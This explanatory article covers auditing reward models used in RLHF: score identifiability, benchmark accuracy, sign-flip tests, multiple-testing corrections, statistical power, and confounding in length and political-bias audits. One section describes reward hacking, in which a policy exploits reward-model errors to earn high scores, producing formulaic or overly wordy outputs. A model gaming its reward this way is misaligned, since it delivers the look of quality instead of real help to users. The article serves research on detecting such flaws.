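# Testing hypotheses about what reward models have learned, and generalising from the results

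## What a reward model is and what an audit of it claims

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for responses that people are likely to prefer. Developers use it in place of human judgement because training a chatbot requires judging far more responses than people can read. They collect a limited set of human comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and use it to score everything else. The language model that learns to obtain high scores is called the policy, and this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

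The policy learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives extra points for length or bold text as well as for correctness, training pushes the policy towards those too. Researchers audit a reward model to find out which features of a response raise its score. They say the model "prefers" these features, where preferring one response to another means giving it a higher score.

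### How comparisons become scores

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline. Developers take a language model already fine-tuned on good example answers and have it write two answers to the same prompt. Human labellers then mark the better one. The reward model often starts as a copy of that language model (its base model), with one extra layer that turns the network's final internal state into a number. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey, lists other sources of feedback besides human labellers, including other language models, fixed rules and tools such as compilers.

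A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for the statistics of paired comparisons links the comparisons to the scores. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]

Dividing through by the numerator gives 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the difference between the two scores. If the scores are 2.0 and 1.0, their exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, so the predicted probability that the first response wins is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Adding 5 to both scores changes the exponentials to 1,096.6 and 403.4, but the probability stays the same because d is still 1.

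Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' choices more probable. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the chosen response. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the first response and 1.31 if they chose the second, so a wrong ordering produces a larger loss and moves the scores further.

Developers then use the finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest score, with no further training. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains the policy to maximise the average score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is a coefficient β multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy from the starting model, a standard measure of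 how much one probability distribution differs from another.

### The free constant

Adding 5 changed nothing because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. The two responses in a training pair always share a prompt, so the constant can also differ from one prompt to the next. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) notes that any reward model r(x, y) is equivalent to every model of the form r(x, y) + C(x), where C(x) depends only on the prompt, and that the training data cannot be used to distinguish them. The constant does not affect reinforcement learning either. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best policy under the penalised objective gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(r/β). Adding a constant for a prompt multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, which cancels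 when the weights are scaled to sum to one.

In an audit, the difference between two scores on the same prompt is therefore interpretable, but a raw score on its own is not. A score of 4.1 for a poem and 2.3 for an answer to a tax question does not show that the model rates the poem higher. To get definite numbers, statisticians impose a convention, and *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) recommends making the scores sum to zero. Eisenstein and colleagues ran into the problem when they wanted to take the median score of several reward models, which is meaningless if each model's scores are shifted by a different constant. They added a small term to the loss that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

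The level of a raw score can carry information about quality. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled 1,512 human-rated responses to 378 prompts and, for each of six reward models, kept the 30% with the highest raw scores. The kept responses had a mean helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the average score of separate reference responses to the same prompt. This did not change any ranking within a prompt, but it lowered the helpfulness of the selection for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The two largest losses came from models trained only on pairs. The constant therefore held information about quality in these models, even where the loss did not train for it, but an auditor cannot assume the same of a model nobody has checked.

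Comparing scores across models is harder still, because each model has its own constants and range. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) rescales each model's scores to run from 0 to 1 over a shared dataset, then records only which of two responses each model scored higher. Recording choices instead of scores makes the models comparable. The rescaling preserves order, so it doesn't change any of those choices.

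### Three families

The account so far applies to scalar (or discriminative) reward models, the main subject of the audits in later sections. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two other families.

Generative reward models are language models that give their judgments as text. They may write a critique, pick a winner or give a score, and researchers can also read off the probability of the word that stands for a verdict. Coarse scores produce ties. For example, when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used the mean of ten sampled one-digit ratings as the score from each of two commercial judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, 27 and 36 percent of same-prompt pairs tied. Auditors of such judges therefore have to decide how to count ties, which is rarely necessary with a scalar model.

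The last family has no separate reward model at all. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy straight from the preference pairs. A reward is nevertheless implicit in the result:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the trained policy gives to the response, and π₀(y | x) is the probability under the starting model. A response has a high implicit reward if training made it much more likely. The term with Z(x) would take a great deal of computation, but it depends only on the prompt, so it is another free constant and cancels in any comparison of two responses to one prompt. DPO policies can therefore be tested on the same pairs as scalar models, though the two kinds of reward behave differently. In *RewardBench*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) found that one DPO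 policy with 70 billion parameters correctly ordered 97.5% of the benchmark's chat pairs but only 52.8% of the pairs in older preference test sets, where the leading scalar models correctly ordered a little over 70%.

### Accuracy, and why it does not answer the question

RewardBench was the first widely used test of reward models. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a right response and a wrong one, such as working code and code with a bug, or a refusal and a harmful answer. The reward model scores both responses, and its accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right one scores higher. Guessing gives 50%. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), uses one right response and three wrong ones in most domains, so guessing gives 25% there. The best model at publication, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1.

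Accuracy is worth knowing because it tracks performance in best-of-n sampling, though it tracks the results of reinforcement learning much less closely. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and the quality of the answers that each model picked in best-of-n sampling. But when they trained policies with 17 reward models, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, provided that the reward model and policy had the same ancestry and similar training prompts. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top models, scores on the first RewardBench correlate negatively with the results of RLHF.

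For an auditor, the more basic problem is that accuracy combines a model's judgments on pairs of responses that differ in many ways at once. On prompts with a precise instruction, such as answering without the letter u, the Skywork model scored 66.3%, so on about one prompt in three it gave the top score to a response that broke the instruction. The percentage would be the same whether those responses were longer, more fluent, or closer to what the base model would have written. A high rank is also no reason to skip an audit. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models for bias, including this Skywork model, which still led RewardBench 2 at the time.

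### The parts of an audit claim

An audit claim is narrower and more informative than an accuracy figure. It specifies an attribute, a prompt distribution, a comparison and a model. In a small example from *Alignment Tampering* (2026), the attribute is the presence of the keyword "AI" in a response, and the model is a reward model from the study's own experiments. The prompts are 1,000 requests, unseen in the reward model's training, from HH-RLHF, a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. The comparison is between two responses that GPT-4.1-mini wrote to each prompt, similar in content, one with the keyword and one without. The reward model scored the response with the keyword higher in 76.9% of pairs, and the mean scores were 5.84 with the keyword and 5.23 without.

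We can subtract those two means despite the free constant, because every prompt contributes one response to each side and its constant cancels. If the responses with the keyword had answered different prompts from those without it, the gap of 0.61 could have come from the prompts alone. The win rate shows that this reward model favoured the keyword often, but the gap shows that it did so by a modest amount on average. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.61 corresponds to a preference probability of only 0.65.

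The claim may fail if any one part of it changes. Four outside reward models, scoring the same kind of pairs, gave lower average scores to the responses with the keyword. It is therefore false that reward models in general favour the word "AI", although the narrow claim holds. The result also doesn't cover programming questions, which are a different prompt distribution. The comparison assumes that the two responses differ in nothing else that matters, and much of the work on counterfactual pairs goes into making that true.

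Zang and colleagues instead disturb a labelled pair in some realistic way, for instance by adding typing errors to the prompt, and measure how far the model's confidence in the right response falls. Suppose the right response's score drops from 2.0 to 1.1 while the wrong response's score stays at 1.0. The right response still scores higher, so accuracy is unchanged, but the probability the model gives it falls from 0.73 to 0.52. They count a model as unsuitable for that kind of disturbance only if the average drop is statistically significant and larger than a margin chosen in advance.

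### When a preference is a bias

None of these measurements shows by itself that anything is wrong. A reward model may be right to prefer longer answers if they are more complete. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes length bias as high scores for long responses regardless of how helpful they are. Identifying this bias therefore requires a reference judgement, which is a verdict on helpfulness from somewhere other than the reward model. A preference is a bias when it consistently favours an attribute that the reference judgement does not.

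Several kinds of judge can supply it. Malik and colleagues use a different one in nearly every domain of RewardBench 2:

| Domain | Prompts | Source of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models, which must agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program that checks the constraint |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote among answers, then a check by hand |
| Safety | 450 | Written rubrics and human annotation |
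| Focus | 495 | Construction: the wrong responses answer an altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Manual verification of the correct answers |

The programs are the most dependable of these but apply to the fewest cases. People can judge almost anything, but their verdicts differ, and Lambert and colleagues put the resulting ceiling on accuracy for some older preference datasets at 60 to 70%. A language model is cheap and consistent, but it may share the bias being tested. Eisenstein and colleagues worried about this because their main evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones. They therefore added a second judge, a general language model with no exposure to that data.

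The reference judgement can also be that two responses are equally good. In the Ties domain, the request to name a colour of the rainbow has seven correct answers, so a reward model has no justification for scoring "red" much higher than "green". The test of the keyword "AI" relies on the same idea. If two responses have the same content, neither should get the higher score three times in four.

### Why audit before training the policy

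The main reason to audit a reward model is reward hacking, in which a policy obtains high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors. The reward model is trained on a fixed set of responses. As the policy changes, its responses become less like those, and the reward model is more likely to misjudge them. Optimisation then favours responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly. A penalty for drifting from the original policy slows this process but does not correct the errors.

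Eisenstein and colleagues showed that reward models with similar accuracy can still prefer different answers. For each of several tasks and model sizes, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. On dialogue data, the largest models had a mean accuracy of 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so they would have looked interchangeable on a benchmark. Yet two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Assistants trained on such models overused formulaic answer formats, and summarisers trained on them for quality became too wordy.

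Finding such a habit in a finished policy requires a full training run, whereas testing the reward model requires only a set of responses and the time to score them. DPO doesn't allow this earlier test, because its implicit reward exists only once the policy does. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried combining five reward models into one score. This reduced reward hacking, but the habits remained wherever all five models made the same mistake. Comparing models cannot reveal an error they all share, so someone has to suspect the attribute and test for it.

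## Turning a suspicion into a statistical test

Suppose an auditor suspects that a reward model judges less reliably when users make typing errors. In a small sample of prompts, the suspicion could appear correct by chance, and even a real effect could be too small to matter. Zang and colleagues designed Reward Auditor to address these two problems separately. The auditor measures how much a perturbation, such as added typing errors, lowers the model's confidence, then calculates how likely a drop that large would be by chance.

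### From scores to paired differences

The auditor starts with N labelled pairs, each made up of a prompt, a better response and a worse one. The model's confidence, M, is the probability that the better one wins under the Bradley–Terry formula. The auditor then perturbs every pair, for example by swapping and deleting letters in the prompt, and has the model score it again, which gives a second confidence M′. The drop for pair i is

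Δᵢ = Mᵢ − M′ᵢ

Subtracting within pairs matters because pairs vary widely in difficulty. A model's confidence may be 0.55 on one pair and 0.99 on another, and that spread could hide an average fall of 0.04 if the auditor compared the two sets of confidences without matching them pair by pair.

The formula flattens out towards 0 and 1, so the same change in the gap between two scores lowers confidence less when the gap starts out large. If the gap shrinks from 1 to 0, confidence falls from 0.73 to 0.50. If it shrinks from 5 to 4, confidence falls only from 0.993 to 0.982. A reward model with widely spaced scores can therefore look steadier than one with closely spaced scores, even when typing errors shrink the gaps in both models by the same amount.

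The null hypothesis is that the average drop is zero. The alternative is that it is greater than zero. The auditor summarises the sample with two numbers:

d = mean of Δ / standard deviation of Δ

t = d × √N

The paired Cohen's d measures the size of the effect. It is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops, and it does not grow as the auditor adds pairs. The t-statistic measures the strength of the evidence, so the same d gives a larger t in a larger sample.

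If 100 pairs have a mean drop of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.20, then d = 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.2 and t = 0.2 × 10 = 2.0.

### Flipping the signs

A p-value is the probability of a t at least this large if the null hypothesis is true. The textbook method for calculating it assumes that the drops are normally distributed. Zang and colleagues tested this assumption for 26 reward models under ten perturbations and rejected normality in about two-thirds of the 260 combinations. They therefore use a method that Ronald Fisher introduced in 1935, which *Multiple testing* (2026) illustrates with the heights of paired maize plants.

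If a perturbation has no systematic effect, each drop could just as well have been a rise of the same size. For example, six drops of 0.10, 0.08, 0.06, 0.05, 0.04 and −0.02 sum to 0.31. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to assign plus and minus signs to these six sizes. Only the observed arrangement and the one with six plus signs give a sum of 0.31 or more, so the p-value is 2/64, or about 0.031.

With 100 pairs there are more than 10³⁰ arrangements, so the auditor draws B of them at random and counts the number c whose t is at least as large as the observed one. The p-value is then

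p = (c + 1) / (B + 1)

The added 1 counts the observed arrangement among those that could have occurred. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that without it, a test in which no draw reached the observed value would give p = 0, which no finite number of draws can justify. Adding 1 also keeps the false alarm rate from exceeding the threshold. Zang and colleagues calculate that with 100 draws and a threshold of 0.05, the simpler formula c/B gives a false alarm 5.9% of the time. The corrected formula lowers this to just under 5%.

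In the worked example, about 240 of 9,999 random arrangements would reach t = 2.0, so p is 241/10,000, or about 0.024. With B draws, the smallest p the formula can give is 1/(B + 1), so an auditor with a strict threshold needs many draws. A small sample also limits how small p can be, however many draws the auditor makes. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) applies a two-sided version of the test to eight paired differences, so p cannot fall below 2/256.

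Zang and colleagues also tried other statistics in place of t. The p-values based on the mean, the trimmed mean and t had rank correlations of at least 0.95, which they take as a sign of robustness. For the mean and t, though, the agreement follows from algebra. Flipping signs doesn't change the sum of the squared drops, so both statistics rank the arrangements in the same order. *Exact Inference in Fixed-Effect Regressions with Concentrated Identifying Variation* (2026) makes this point about a related test.

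### Ten suspicions at once

Auditors usually have more than one suspicion to test. If they run ten independent tests on a flawless model, each at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each p-value must then fall below 0.005, so a p-value of 0.024 is no longer significant.

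The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results the auditor reports. The auditor sorts the ten p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05 × k/10. The results with the k smallest p-values count as findings. The thresholds rise from 0.005 for the smallest value to 0.05 for the largest. If the smallest value is 0.024 and the other nine are above 0.05, none meets its threshold, so the suspicion about typing errors does not count as a finding.

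Suppose the five smallest p-values are instead 0.001, 0.004, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.024. The fifth threshold is 0.025, so all five count, including the 0.024 that failed before. A borderline result is more credible when the model has several clearer weaknesses, because a false alarm would make up a smaller share of the findings.

Zang and colleagues adjust the procedure because some groups of perturbations may do harm more often than others. They give each test a weight w, an estimate between 0 and 1 of the probability that its null hypothesis is true, and change the threshold to 0.05 × k/(10w). A lone p-value of 0.024 would pass only if w were about 0.21 or lower, and one small p-value in a group of five gives little reason to estimate w that low.

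Their proof also guarantees little in an audit of this size. It bounds the false discovery rate by 0.05 plus several terms that shrink as the number of tests grows, and with ten tests one of those terms alone is at least 0.34. The true rate may be far lower, but the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure gives an auditor with ten independent tests a stronger guarantee.

### What the audit of 26 models found

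Zang and colleagues ran the test on 26 reward models with pairs from RM-Bench, a public benchmark that covers chat, mathematics, code and safety. Five of the ten perturbations change the prompt: quotation marks around the request, extra spaces around punctuation, a random username, a random web link, and typing errors. The other five change the responses: greater length, Markdown structure, synonyms, translation into another language, and translation combined with Markdown structure.

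These are the effect sizes (d) for six of the models on the chat pairs under five of the perturbations. Bold marks a drop that Zang and colleagues report as significant.

| Model | Family | Web link | Typing errors | Greater length | Synonyms | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B | Scalar | −0.088 | −0.040 | 0.094 | 0.008 | −0.074 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Scalar | 0.109 | 0.174 | 0.190 | 0.026 | 0.182 |
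| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Generative | −0.007 | 0.043 | 0.002 | −0.221 | **0.229** |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct-v1.0 | DPO | −0.117 | 0.067 | **0.774** | **0.266** | **0.458** |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | **0.255** | **0.271** | −0.382 | **0.449** | **0.549** |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | Scalar | **0.530** | **0.385** | −0.202 | **0.376** | **0.741** |

Zang and colleagues report that 21 of 26 models failed on both prompt and response perturbations, but their table shows 22 models with at least one significant drop, of which 15 had significant drops from both kinds of perturbation. Translation caused significant drops in 22 models, synonyms in 20, a random web link in 13, and quotation marks around the request in only two.

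A significant loss of confidence did not usually change which response scored higher. Translation changed accuracy by more than five percentage points in only three of the 26 models. This supports using confidence as the more sensitive measure, but it also means that many of the failures would not affect best-of-n sampling, which depends only on the order of the scores.

The table seems to show the effect of correcting for ten tests. Zang and colleagues report accuracy changes for chat in steps of 1/129, which implies 129 pairs. With that many pairs, the effect of 0.190 for greater length in Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 corresponds to t = 2.2 and an uncorrected p of about 0.016, yet it does not count as significant. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 has a significant result for random usernames with a smaller effect of 0.170. Benjamini–Hochberg applied to each model's ten tests would produce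 this pattern, because the second model has five clearer failures and the first has none. However, the synonym result for Qwen3-8B does not fit this explanation, since it is significant with an effect of only 0.109.

The models were much steadier on mathematics and code than on chat. Of the 260 combinations of model and perturbation, 107 gave a significant drop on chat, 28 on mathematics and 16 on code. Zang and colleagues conclude that reward models are robust only where answers are objective.

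The test can show that a rewrite lowered the model's confidence, but not that the drop was a mistake. Two of Zang and colleagues' example rewrites change the content as well as the style. In the synonym example, the original calls the Danish dish flæskesteg a roast beef dish made from pork belly, and the rewrite drops the mistaken "beef". In the example that lengthens the response, a correct answer of Tuesday becomes an incorrect answer of Wednesday. If a rewrite corrects the worse response or adds an error to the better one, a good reward model should become less confident. Such changes may account for part of the drop in confidence from synonyms, and the test cannot separate that part from the effect of a weakness in the model.

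### Whether the decision matches the definition

Under Zang and colleagues' rule, a model fails only if the drop is statistically significant and the effect size exceeds a chosen margin, m. A margin is sensible because a large enough sample will make even a trivial drop significant. But the framework uses m on two different scales.

Under the definition, a model is suitable if its average confidence falls by no more than m, so m is a difference in probability. The decision rule instead compares m with Cohen's d, which has no units. If m is 0.05 in the worked example, the average drop of 0.04 is within the margin and the model is suitable by definition, but the rule rejects it because its d of 0.2 exceeds m. Confidence always lies between 0 and 1, so the standard deviation of the drops can hardly exceed 1, and dividing a positive drop by it will not make the drop smaller. The rule is therefore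 stricter than the definition for every significant result when both use the same m.

Standardising can also reverse the ranking of two models. If model A loses 0.02 in confidence on average with a standard deviation of 0.05, and model B loses 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.50, their d values are 0.4 and 0.2. Model B then appears half as vulnerable, even though it loses five times as much confidence. An auditor should therefore report the average drop alongside d.

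Zang and colleagues use only one numerical margin, in an experiment on training policies. They set m to the largest effect size among the models whose drop was not significant. For a fixed number of pairs, t is d multiplied by a constant, so almost any model with a significant drop will exceed that margin, and the second condition adds very little to the first.

Even with the units corrected, the rule would not show that the true drop exceeds the margin, because the p-value only compares the drop with zero. Suppose m is an average drop of 0.03. The observed drop of 0.04 is larger, but with a standard error of 0.02 the excess is only half a standard error. The auditor can instead subtract 0.03 from every drop before flipping the signs, which tests the null hypothesis that the average drop is at most 0.03. *Nonparametric methods controlling the median of the false discovery proportion* (2025)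 covers this form of the test. In this example the test gives t = 0.5 and a p-value of about 0.31, so the data do not show that the model breaches the margin.

The direction of the test also matters. On safety pairs where the better response is a refusal, Markdown structure had an effect of −1.887 on the reward model ArmoRM, a very large rise in confidence. Zang and colleagues test only for drops, because they don't consider a rise a risk that needs fixing. But such a rise is evidence that formatting sways a model's judgment, so checking for that influence requires a two-sided test.

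### When the drops are not symmetric

Flipping signs assumes that, under the null hypothesis, a drop and a rise of the same size are equally likely. An average drop of zero does not guarantee this symmetry, which Zang and colleagues state as a separate assumption. In an appendix, they instead describe the null hypothesis as the two sets of confidences having the same distribution, but that does not guarantee symmetry either. For example, if confidence goes from 0.6 to 0.7 in one pair, from 0.7 to 0.8 in a second and from 0.8 to 0.6 in a third, the same three values appear before and after, but the drops are −0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, which are not symmetric around zero. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* explains that the test needs the two conditions to be interchangeable within each pair.

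A lopsided distribution can produce false alarms. Suppose a perturbation lowers confidence by 0.05 on 90% of pairs and raises it by 0.45 on the other 10%, so the true average drop is zero. A sample of 20 pairs has a 12% chance of containing none of the large rises. The auditor then sees 20 identical drops, and the test gives a highly significant result. With 100 pairs, the rate of false alarms at the 0.05 level falls to about 6%. If a few large drops balance many small rises instead, the test tends to miss real effects.

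The problem shrinks with larger samples because the sign-flip test does not need symmetry as the sample size tends to infinity. *Robust testing in generalized linear models by sign-flipping score contributions* (2019) proves this for a broad class of tests. *Exact Inference in Fixed-Effect Regressions with Concentrated Identifying Variation* gives a similar result under the explicit condition that no single observation contributes a substantial share of the total variance. An auditor with a hundred or more pairs can usually rely on this, unless a handful of pairs account for most of the effect.

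The checks that Zang and colleagues ran do not show whether flipping signs is valid for their own data. Their normality test combines skewness (how lopsided a distribution is) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are), and it rejected normality for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B under all ten perturbations. Flipping signs is still valid if heavy tails caused this, but skewness would put symmetry in doubt, and the combined figure cannot distinguish the two. Zang and colleagues also show that their p-values agree closely with those of the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which they treat as free of assumptions about the data. But the Wilcoxon test also relies on symmetry when it tests for a shift, so skewed drops could distort the results of both tests. A histogram of the drops would be more useful.

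### When no significant drop appears

A p-value above 0.05 may mean that the model has no weakness or that the sample was too small to reveal one, and auditors can easily mistake the second case for the first. For example, quotation marks around the request had an effect of 0.131 on Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B in chat, which was not significant, while synonyms had a significant effect of 0.136 in code. The effects are nearly equal, but the code sample seems to have been larger, since the steps in the accuracy figures imply 228 pairs for code and 129 for chat.

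A power calculation shows in advance how likely an audit is to detect an effect of a given size. For a one-sided paired test, the number of pairs needed is roughly

N = ((z₁ + z₂) / d)²

where z₁ is 1.645 for a threshold of 0.05 and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detection. An effect of 0.2 needs about 155 pairs, and an effect of 0.1 needs about 620. With the Bonferroni threshold for ten tests, z₁ rises to 2.576 and an effect of 0.2 needs about 290 pairs. The worked example, with its 100 pairs, had only a 64% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2 even before any correction.

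The same approximation applies to the 129 chat pairs and the 529 mathematics pairs in the audit of 26 models:

| True effect size | Chat, threshold 0.05 | Chat, threshold 0.005 | Mathematics, threshold 0.05 | Mathematics, threshold 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31% | 7% | 74% | 39% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 38% | over 99% | 98% |
| 0.3 | 96% | 80% | over 99% | over 99% |

The chat audit would often miss an effect of 0.1, so the four models that passed every chat test may still have small weaknesses. The good results on mathematics are more convincing because those tests used more pairs. They still found fewer drops, so a lack of power cannot explain the difference between the two domains.

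Power describes what an audit could find, as judged before anyone sees the data. To support a claim that a weakness is absent or negligible, the auditor needs an equivalence test. The null hypothesis in this test is that the drop is at least as large as some margin, and the auditor tries to reject it.

Suppose a second model has a mean drop of 0.01, again with 100 pairs and a standard deviation of 0.20. The ordinary test gives t = 0.5 and p of about 0.31, which doesn't show whether there is a real drop. But suppose the auditor decided beforehand that a drop below 0.05 would be harmless. The observed drop is 0.04, or two standard errors, below that margin. The p-value against a drop of 0.05 or more is about 0.024, so the auditor can conclude that the drop is smaller than 0.05. With a margin of 0.03, the distance is only one standard error and p is about 0.16, so the same data do not rule out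 a drop of 0.03 or more.

That test covers only drops. To rule out a large change in either direction, the auditor runs a second test against a rise of 0.05. Both tests succeed at the 0.05 level when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.05 and 0.05. Here the interval runs from −0.023 to 0.043, so both succeed. For the first model, the mean drop is 0.04 and the interval runs from 0.007 to 0.073. That drop is probably real, but it could be smaller or larger than the 0.05 margin.

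An audit is safer if it can also return a third verdict, "not enough data", in unclear cases. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes a strict rule under which researchers may claim that a new method beats an old one only if a confidence interval lies above zero and a sign-flip test gives p below 0.05. Otherwise they make no claim. This default is cautious when the claim is an improvement, but in an audit the claim is a flaw, so the same default would let a poorly tested model pass.

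### Which prompts and which model a p-value covers

Every random draw in the sign-flip test uses the same reward model and varies only the signs of the drops on different pairs. The p-value therefore supports generalising from the sampled prompts to others of the same kind, but only for this model.

The test must also count each independent prompt as one pair. If an auditor writes five rewrites for each of 100 prompts, the 500 drops provide less evidence than drops from 500 separate prompts would, because drops on the same prompt tend to be similar. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* handles repeated measurements by using one difference per cluster. An auditor can likewise average the five drops for each prompt and then flip the signs of the 100 averages.

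"Prompts of the same kind" can be a narrow category. Zang and colleagues repeated their chat audit with pairs from the original RewardBench. Greater length had caused significant drops in four of 26 models on RM-Bench, but it caused them in 20 of 26 on RewardBench. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the effect went from −0.382 to 0.420, meaning that greater length made the model more confident on one set of chat pairs and less confident on the other. A larger sample from either benchmark would have made the result for that benchmark more precise, but it would not have revealed the disagreement.

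Adding prompts provides even less support for a claim about other reward models. An auditor could get a tiny p-value by testing one model on a million pairs, but would still have tested only one model. Auditing 26 models helps, but the sign-flip test treats each model separately, and the count of 22 failures describes only the models in the table. Several of them also share a base model, so they provide fewer than 26 independent observations.

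## Testing preferences with existing preference datasets

The easiest way to test a suspected preference for an attribute is to score existing responses, because nobody has to write new ones. Public preference datasets contain many thousands of responses, usually with a human verdict on each pair. The auditor scores the responses with the reward model, marks which ones have the attribute, and compares their scores with those of the rest. But the auditor doesn't control how the responses differ, so those with the attribute may also differ from the rest in other ways that affect the score.

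### Confounding

Suppose an auditor has one long and one short answer to each of 100 questions, and the reward model ignores length. It gives 3.0 to every correct answer and 1.0 to every wrong one.

| | Number of long answers | Mean score, long | Number of short answers | Mean score, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 3.0 | 40 | 3.0 |
| Wrong | 20 | 1.0 | 60 | 1.0 |
| All | 100 | 2.6 | 100 | 1.8 |

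Length has no effect on any score, but the long answers score 0.8 higher on average because more of them are correct. This is an example of confounding, in which two attributes tend to occur together, so a comparison meant to measure the effect of one also picks up the effect of the other. Subtracting scores within each prompt does not remove the confounding. The average difference is still 0.8, and a sign-flip test on these 100 pairs would give a p-value below 0.001 even though length does not cause the difference.

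If the auditor compares long and short answers among the correct ones only, the gap disappears. A regression can adjust for several attributes at once. Both methods work only for confounders the auditor has thought of and measured, so many researchers instead rewrite responses so that only the attribute under test changes.

### Length

Researchers have studied length more than any other attribute in this way. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets. WebGPT has human judgements of long answers to general questions, Stack ranks answers to technical questions by upvotes, and RLCD has dialogues in which a language model wrote one reply when prompted for a good answer and another when prompted for a bad one. For each test prompt, they calculated the correlation between length and score across eight generated responses. A correlation of 1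 would mean that the score rises in a perfect straight line with length.

They then discarded training pairs until the preferred response was shorter as often as it was longer at each length difference, and trained new reward models on the balanced data.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred response is longer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of length and score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
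| Accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy after balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |

The correlation alone does not prove a bias, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge. Their better evidence is that when the reward model confidently contradicted the label on a training pair, it had scored the longer response higher in the great majority of cases. But confounding could produce some of this pattern. If a pair in the invented example were mislabelled, the reward model would confidently score the correct answer higher, and the correct answer is usually the longer one. Accuracy on WebGPT fell to 52.6% after balancing, barely better than guessing. This also suggests that the original model relied heavily on length, although balancing left the new model with fewer pairs to learn from.

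Later audits still find the correlation. *One Bias After Another* reports rank correlations between length and reward of 0.27 to 0.37, including for models it describes as trained to have no length bias. These are overall correlations, whereas Singhal and colleagues averaged the correlations found within each prompt, so the lower figures are not evidence that the problem has shrunk.

Part of the correlation with length seems to be justified. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues in which two methods of removing the correlation lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. People also differ in how long they want responses to be. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated responses from 21 language models.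 Participants who asked for shorter answers in written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. How much credit length should get therefore depends on the prompt and the user, and a single correlation averages over these differences.

### Political statements matched by topic

Researchers can reduce confounding by using pairs that differ mainly in the attribute being tested. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo write TwinViews, a set of 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair has a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, and the instructions asked for similar style and length. All three public reward models they tested scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The lean was stronger in larger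 models, but the models also had different training data, so the effect of size can't be separated from the effect of the data.

The political lean varied by topic. In a regression over the three models, the estimated reward for right-leaning statements on climate change was about 1.37 points lower than for left-leaning ones. On taxation it was about 0.13 points higher, but this difference is smaller than the standard error of either coefficient used to calculate it, so it is compatible with no preference.

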